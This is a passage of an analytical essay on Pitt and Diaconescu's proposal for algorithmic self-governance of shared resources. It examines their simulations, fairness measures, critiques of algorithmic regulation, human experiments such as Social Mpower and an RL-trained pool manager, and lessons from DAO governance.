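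Each agent also keeps a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The score rises when the agent receives at least what it demanded and falls otherwise. An agent whose score stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds leaves the group for good.

The experimenters generated random populations of compliant and non-compliant agents. They compared the full method with versions that used fixed weights, rationing or random allocation, and in some trials they let agents choose among groups with different methods. Only the full method, with all the relevant canons and self-chosen weights, produced a group that lasted and benefited its compliant members. Compliant agents also preferred to join such a group. The full method was fairer than rationing or fixed weights, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Pitt and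 colleagues give no figures for the size of these differences.

The comparison was biased against rationing from the start. Suppose three agents each demand 10 units and the pool holds 20. A ration gives each of them 6.67, and all three become less satisfied, just as if they had received nothing. A queue gives two of them 10 and satisfies both. If an unsatisfied agent loses a tenth of its score each time, one that starts at 0.5 is down to 0.17 after ten rounds of rationing, and it will soon leave if the threshold is higher than that. Treating a partial share like no share makes sense for a computing job that cannot run on two thirds of the memory it needs, but less sense for a household, which can still do a lot with two thirds of its electricity.

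Fixed weights are a better test because they produce the same kind of queue as self-chosen weights. The self-chosen weights did better, which is evidence for letting members adjust the rules, at least in this simulation. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the experimenters chose the fixed weights, since a poor set would be easy to beat.

In the microgrid study, Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues also found that self-chosen weights balanced the different ideas of justice better than other methods, and held up better when an outside authority interfered with the allocation. But they assumed that monitoring was free and that generators reported their limits honestly, so they did not test the method against cheats.

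### Fair over time

The full method produced rather unfair allocations in single rounds, but they added up to a very fair total. Pitt and Mertzani introduce the problem of fair division with flatmates who have one biscuit left, and extending their example shows how this can happen. Suppose three flatmates get one biscuit a day and take turns to eat it. On any single day, one has everything and two have nothing, which gives a Gini index of 2/3. The index for the running total is 1/3 after two days and 0 after three. In the experiments, the index compared how much of their total demand agents had received, so an agent with small demands did not count as badly treated for receiving less.

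Members could take turns without using Rescher's canons or voting, and a lottery would share the resource nearly as evenly over time. If a lottery fully serves a random half of the members in each round, and all have the same demand, the Gini index is 0.5 in each round but only about 0.06 after a hundred rounds. Pitt and Diaconescu say that their method can be fairer than random assignment, but Pitt and colleagues claim only that it can be fairer than rationing and fixed weights, and the 2024 lecture contains only that claim too. The method's advantage over a lottery is probably that it rewards good behaviour. Several of the canons move a cheat down the queue, whereas a lottery gives a cheat the same chance as everyone else.

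The Gini index cannot measure this advantage. Its score is perfect when every agent has received the same share of its demand. This is a form of equality, the first of the canons that Rescher considered inadequate alone. If members vote to reward contribution and the program does so, the result scores as less fair. The index is also calculated from what agents ask for rather than what they need, so an agent that needs 5 units, asks for 10 and receives 5 appears to have been half served.

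### Would people accept it?

Going without heating two days in three would harm a household in a way that going without a biscuit would not. Pitt and Diaconescu warn that people may prefer a stable, somewhat unfair life to a fair but volatile one. This warning applies directly to their own result, because the method achieves long-run fairness through unequal rounds. Guaranteeing every household a minimum and queuing only for the rest would reduce the swings, but the chapter does not consider this.

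Their other worry was that members would tire of endless renegotiation. In the microgrid study, generators share out the load every hour and vote on nine criteria each time, so a household on the same schedule would face 24 ballots a day. Software could vote on the household's behalf, as the agents do, by supporting whichever canon had just served the household best. But then nobody in the house would be considering whether the rules were fair, and that consideration was the reason for expecting people to choose better rules than agents.

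Another problem arises when someone belongs to several communities with incompatible ideas of fairness. For example, a family with a sick child and no solar panels might come first on a street that shares electricity mainly by need, but last in a housing co-operative that shares the cost of new batteries mainly by contribution. The algorithm can reconcile the canons within each group because the members vote on a single set of weights, but no vote covers both groups. The simulated agents could leave a group that treated them badly and look for another, but a family cannot easily move house. Pitt and Diaconescu list the problem as unresolved and say that software could handle it once someone has solved it in theory.

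### Asking people how they are treated

Pitt and Mertzani argue that there is a fair way to share something, provided that everyone agrees on the legitimate claims and on how to adapt them. They add that fairness is also a subjective experience. In *Equity in environmental governance*, a study of jointly managed marine resources, Gurney, Mangubhai and colleagues note that perceived unfairness breeds conflict and undermines cooperation. Equal shares, which give a Gini index of 0, are therefore little help if the members feel cheated.

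In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources* (2017), Pitt and Diaconescu proposed making this experience part of the system. Interactional justice, a term from sociology, concerns whether an institution treats the people affected by its decisions with respect and explains those decisions to them. In their version, each member judges how the institution has treated them, by whatever standard they choose. The members then combine these judgements through their social network into a collective verdict. If the verdict is bad, they reform the rules.

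Pitt and Diaconescu hope that this would make an institution "quasi-stable", an idea they take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and the philosopher John Rawls. A quasi-stable system stays as it is until something disturbs it, then settles into a new arrangement instead of returning to the old one. They offer this as a hypothesis about community energy systems and report no experiment.

The proposal would reduce fatigue, since members would reform the rules only when enough of them were unhappy, instead of adjusting the weights after every round. It would also let people object directly to volatility. For example, a household that had gone without heating two nights in three could complain even if its total over the year equalled its neighbours'.

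It does less for a household that is alone in being unhappy. If nine neighbours are content and one is freezing, the collective verdict may well be good, and the rules will stay. Members who would gain from a reform also have a reason to exaggerate their unhappiness, and the software can check that no better than it can check their needs. The family with the sick child is no better off, because its street and its co-operative would each collect their own verdict, and both might be satisfied with their rules.

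## How does the proposal differ from other regulation by algorithm, and does it work for people?

In 2013, a year before Pitt and Diaconescu's chapter appeared, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a different way of governing by software in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in *Beyond Transparency*. Like them, he complained that rules change too slowly to keep up with what they regulate. He wanted legislators to write broad goals into law and regulators to update the detailed rules constantly, as programmers update code. Software would measure in real time whether the rules were achieving the goals and adjust them, and people would periodically check that the software worked properly.

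One of O'Reilly's examples was speeding. Cameras and GPS could be used to fine every driver who broke the limit, and the limit could change with the traffic and the weather. Another was taxis, where passengers' ratings remove bad drivers. He thought ratings did more for good service than any amount of government regulation.

### Who sets the goal?

O'Reilly's scheme requires a deep understanding of the desired outcome. In February 2014, Tim McCormick publicly asked him how it could work for problems on which people's values conflict. For example, setting a variable speed limit involves weighing travel time against injuries, and sensors can't determine how much travel time an injury is worth.

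The writer Evgeny Morozov objected more broadly that algorithmic regulation bypasses politics. In an October 2014 New Yorker essay, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, he described its aim as replacing politicians' rigid rules with feedback from customers and their gadgets, so that a one-star rating replaces a law. According to a summary of an earlier argument, published by IEET in January 2014, he also worried that powerful algorithms would nudge people's decisions in particular directions.

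The legal scholar Karen Yeung later gave the term a widely cited definition in *Algorithmic regulation* (2018). She applied it to decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually collecting data from whatever they regulate. Such a system adjusts its operation where necessary to reach a "pre-specified goal". Her definition leaves open who sets that goal. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) observed, in a later article with the same main title, that in practice those in charge often impose the rules instead of negotiating them.

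| | O'Reilly | Systems that Ulbricht and Yeung describe | Pitt and Diaconescu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Legislators | Whoever sets up the system | The members |
| Who can change the rules? | Regulators and their software | Often the operator alone | The members |
| Who checks compliance? | Sensors, regulators and customers | Software that collects data continuously | Members or their appointees, with software doing the routine checks |

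The proposal largely escapes Morozov's main objection because members of the system have to argue about what they want and vote on how to get it, which is politics on a small scale. At least in principle, nobody else imposes rules on them.

In the simulations, however, engineers had made several decisions before anyone voted. They fixed the top level of rules, defined need as asking for little, and gave equality three of the eight rankings. Ulbricht and Yeung criticise the belief that digital systems offer politically neutral solutions, and their criticism applies to a fairness score as much as to a speed camera. Residents of a street that adopted the algorithm would also be adopting its designers' opinions about fairness, probably without noticing.

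Self-government does not remove the problem of surveillance either, because software can check compliance only by collecting data about the members. O'Reilly himself warned of "mission creep", in which people find new uses for data collected for another purpose. He recommended strict limits on reuse and suggested that a traffic system need not store a car's location while its driver keeps to the speed limit. The chapter proposes no comparable safeguard.

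Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) asked how anyone could appeal against a faulty program they were not allowed to inspect. Pitt and Diaconescu's proposal addresses appeals through Ostrom's sixth principle, which gives members a way to settle disputes. But members who cannot read the code would still need someone to tell them whether it had applied their rule correctly. In the 2012 simulation, the official who imposed a penalty also heard the appeal against it.

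Pitt and Diaconescu recognise some of this danger. They want designers to settle such questions before "irreversibly embedding" governance in technical systems, and they want the software to change along with the society that uses it. Yet they end by asking whether we can risk not trying, given the "dismal, unresponsive performance" of the alternatives. O'Reilly argues from the same impatience. The chapter does not compare the alternatives' performance with that of algorithmic self-governance, and in 2014 no such comparison involving people was available.

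### Less room for judgement

In *Algorithmic governance*, Gritsenko and Wood (2022) examined how algorithms change three existing kinds of governance, including self-governance. They found that in each, algorithms made governing more efficient and gave the people who govern less discretion. Designers make more of the decisions in advance, when they choose which options the system will offer.

Gritsenko and Wood's clearest illustration is again speeding, a case of government from above. In Britain and Cyprus, when an automated system catches a speeding car, the registered keeper receives a fine that resembles an invoice, without an officer having to consider the circumstances first. The keeper can contest the fine in court. Their example of self-governance is the American news media, whose professional bodies set ethical codes that no court enforces. The news media now share the job of controlling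 disinformation with the algorithms of social networks. News organisations do not share a common-pool resource, so the example shows only loosely what would happen in a commons. Gritsenko and Wood also chose their cases to illustrate a theory, and did not measure discretion before and after automation.

Still, the chapter's design has the features Gritsenko and Wood describe. Because its sanctions are automatic, a member who overdraws electricity during a family emergency would first have to deal with a program. They add that governing actors need less commitment when algorithms do the work, meaning they spend less time and effort supervising and mediating. Pitt and Diaconescu would welcome this, since they worry about tiring people with constant negotiation. But some of that effort may keep members attached to an institution, and a community that has handed it over may find few people willing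 to step in when the software fails.

Uber, one of O'Reilly's model services, regulates its drivers by algorithm, and the drivers do not make the rules. Ulbricht and Yeung summarise a study that found it almost impossible for drivers to disobey the app in practice, because the company measures compliance closely and can exclude them. This left drivers little professional discretion and hindered trust and self-organisation. Members who could vote on the rules would have a remedy that Uber's drivers lack, but close measurement could still have some of the same effects on them.

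### Do villages resemble networks?

Another objection concerns Ostrom's theory. Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* points out that the communities in her book had stable populations who expected their children to inherit the land. Their members were fairly similar and depended on one another in many ways, so a good reputation was worth having. Members of online communities are scattered, often anonymous, and able to leave at any time. Ostrom also chose her communities because they had lasted, so they already had working institutions.

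This objection is stronger for some of the chapter's three uses than for others. Neighbours who share solar power see each other often and cannot easily leave, and office workers know who is being noisy. Thousands of strangers who supply traffic data from their phones have almost none of these ties. The objection applies even more strongly to the engineering problem that began the research, because the agents in an open network have only just come into contact.

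The resource may differ from those Ostrom studied as much as the members do. In *A Proposal for Principled Decision-Making Beyond Design Principles*, Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023) argue that Ostrom's principles "do not simply map over" to smart technology, partly because data is an unusual resource. They think it is too early to write new principles and would rather cities ask the same questions about each project, such as who decides, who gains information and what else the recipients could do with it.

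One of their examples is a car park that tells drivers where to find a space. Cameras and weight sensors can both count the free spaces, but cameras also record people and their cars, which would let an operator charge the rich more or share the footage with others. An evaluation that checked only whether the system counts free spaces would miss this difference. There is a similar choice in community energy systems, where a meter that reports each household's total hourly use reveals less than one that identifies each appliance.

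Pitt, Diaconescu and Bollier had anticipated much of this. In Technology and Society they accepted that Ostrom's principles suit small, local, physical resources best, and cited the Kyoto Protocol's failure to reduce carbon emissions as a sign that the principles scale badly. They also argued that the principles are static and give little guidance on how an institution should adapt, and that Ostrom's analysis omitted institutionalised power, which programmers need in order to turn her principles into rules a computer can run. They proposed to build on her theory and overcome these limitations.

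This is a reasonable plan for research, but it answers the objection only where the research has succeeded. The simulations supplied institutionalised power and a working measure of fairness. They addressed unstable membership much less, since the 2012 study didn't allow new members to join.

### What happens when people play?

Nobody appears to have tested the full proposal on people. A proper test would need a group that shares a real resource, writes its own rules, has software enforce them, and can change them when they work badly. Two experiments with human players come close to testing parts of this.

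The first is Social Mpower, a multiplayer computer game about energy that came out of the same research programme. In sessions of about 30 minutes, up to three players ran virtual houses with solar panels. They had to do chores such as laundry and cooking without using up their shared energy. Altogether 87 people played. The designers reported that the share of players who co-ordinated successfully rose from 43.7 per cent without aids to 64.4 per cent with text chat alone, and to 66.7 per cent with chat, a smart meter, live feedback and a prize.

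The higher figures show only how often a statistical model correctly predicted which players would co-ordinate. For the smart meter, the model was right about 12 of the 38 players who succeeded and 36 of the 49 who failed. That is 48 out of 87, the reported 55.2 per cent. Predicting that everyone would fail would have been right 56.3 per cent of the time. The results therefore do not establish that any of the aids helped people to co-ordinate. The game also offered a prize instead of sanctions and had no procedure for disputes, so it left out much of what the chapter proposes to automate.

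The second experiment is much larger and better designed, but the players did not make its rules. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had groups of four people share a pool of 200 units. In each round a "manager" gave units to the players, who decided how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent, though the pool could never exceed 200. If the manager hands out the whole pool, players can keep it full by returning about 71 per cent and sharing the remaining 57 units each round. But each player earns more in the short run by returning nothing.

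The researchers compared three hand-written rules with one that a neural network had learned using simulated players trained to imitate people. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule for 40 rounds.

| Rule for sharing out the pool | Games that lasted to the end | Games that ended with all four players active | Inequality of earnings (Gini index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
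| Shares proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Learned rule | 65% | 55% of those that lasted | Just over 0.2 |

Players under the learned rule earned about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The low inequality under equal shares doesn't count in that rule's favour, because most of those pools collapsed and everyone earned little. The learned rule did less well at keeping everyone in the game. All four players stayed in about 36 per cent of its games, only slightly more than under the half-and-half rule.

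The proportional rule permanently shut out anyone who returned nothing, since a player with no units has nothing to return. The learned rule usually excluded free riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions and supports the 2012 simulation's assumption that offenders behave better after a short suspension. The support is indirect, because the learned rule also shared more equally as the pool filled, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

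Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the learned one. It divides the allocation almost entirely according to what each player contributed until the pool is nearly full. When the pool is 90 per cent full, a tenth of the allocation is split equally, and at 95 per cent about a third is. In a later experiment with 80 groups per rule, an improved version of the learned rule earned players more than the simple one, but they rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. The instructions may explain part of this preference, since they described how the simple rule worked but gave only the aim of the learned one. Even so, the result supports the chapter's demand for feedback that people can understand.

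The experiment also challenges the case for self-governance, because a central planner managed the pool well even though the players could neither talk nor vote. Pitt and Diaconescu exclude a central planner from open networks by definition, but a street of houses could hire one. No group in the experiment governed itself, so we don't know whether a planner would do better than the residents. Koster and colleagues cite earlier laboratory games in which people co-operated more when they could communicate, or vote to exclude free riders. They also had to collect several hundred games between people before training the planner, so that simulated players could learn to imitate human behaviour. A single street could not supply nearly that much experience.

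### Communities that already live under code

Blockchain communities come closest to a large trial of rules enforced by software. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and it can run programs that carry out decisions automatically. Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, use such programs to manage shared money and other resources. Some researchers hoped that DAOs would help with difficulties Ostrom had identified in governing global commons, such as involving very large and culturally diverse groups in decisions.

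*Decentralizing governance* (2025) reports low participation in DAOs. In Decentraland, a DAO that runs a virtual world, an average of 0.79 per cent of voters took part in each decision. Among 30,000 DAOs, 53 per cent had made no proposal in six months, and turnout fell as organisations grew. Every agent in the 2012 simulation voted at every step, so that study cannot show how well an institution works when few members vote.

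Most DAOs also give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own, and anyone can buy tokens. In 2018 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz bought 6 per cent of the voting tokens of MakerDAO, a lending organisation, for $15 million. When few others vote, a stake of that size can decide the result. Large holders can also buy votes or collude, and small holders have little reason to resist because their individual votes rarely change the result.

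One remedy is to make voting power grow more slowly than wealth. If votes equal the square root of tokens held, a member with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. But the same member could regain 10,000 votes by putting one token in each of 10,000 false accounts. The remedy therefore depends on Ostrom's first principle, knowing who the members are, which is hard when they are anonymous.

In Pitt and Diaconescu's proposal, each member has one vote, so nobody could buy control of an energy co-operative this way. Many DAO members are also investors, and may care less about their organisation than neighbours do about their electricity. Apathy is more likely than bought control to be a problem for a co-operative too. If only five of a hundred members vote, three can change the rules for everyone.

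Code has not replaced ordinary governance either. Grimmelmann and Windawi found that blockchain communities need extensive negotiation outside the software to reach agreement. Schneider, in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, argues that economic incentives alone are too narrow a basis for self-government and should operate within a wider politics. DAOs are also subject to outside law, whatever their members agree. In 2023 a US court ruled that Ooki DAO had operated an unregistered trading platform, fined it $643,542 and shut it down. Wyoming, by contrast, has let DAOs register as companies since 2021, which is closer to the recognition Ostrom had in mind.

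### Hijackers, majorities and hidden costs

Pitt and Diaconescu ask how vulnerable their system would be to "hijacking" by outsiders, but do not answer. Judging by the DAOs, a hijacker may be able to join under the rules and wait until the other members stop paying attention, without breaking into anything.

They also ask whether the majority's opinion is always in the community's best interest, although they designed the meso-level to serve what the majority sees as its interests. Their own method of voting on fairness could let a majority repeatedly outvote a minority. Suppose ten households weigh only contribution and need. Six have solar panels and rank higher by contribution, while the other four rank higher by need. If each household gives 2 points to the canon that ranks it higher and 1 to the other, contribution gets 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16 points and need gets 14, so contribution gains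 weight. The program measures both canons by what households supply and request, which need not change with what they receive. The same vote can therefore recur each round until need counts for almost nothing. Including equality would slow this down, but a community that wanted to protect the four households would need a minimum that no vote could remove.

Their last question is about "collateral costs" to society. Some blockchains are an extreme example because they use enormous amounts of electricity to secure their records. *Decentralizing governance* recounts how cryptocurrency miners, attracted by cheap hydroelectric power in Chelan County, Washington, strained the local grid until the utility had to expand it. A neighbourhood energy system would not need mining, so its hidden burdens are more likely to be lost privacy and the time people spend supervising the software.

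Pitt's later work turned to the democracy of classical Athens and to reflexive governance, in which a community examines and revises the way it governs itself. Athens filled most of its offices by lot for a year at a time, which made them hard to buy or keep. Some blockchain communities use a similar method. Aragon, a platform for creating DAOs, settles disputes through jurors drawn at random, who lose their staked tokens if they fail to vote.
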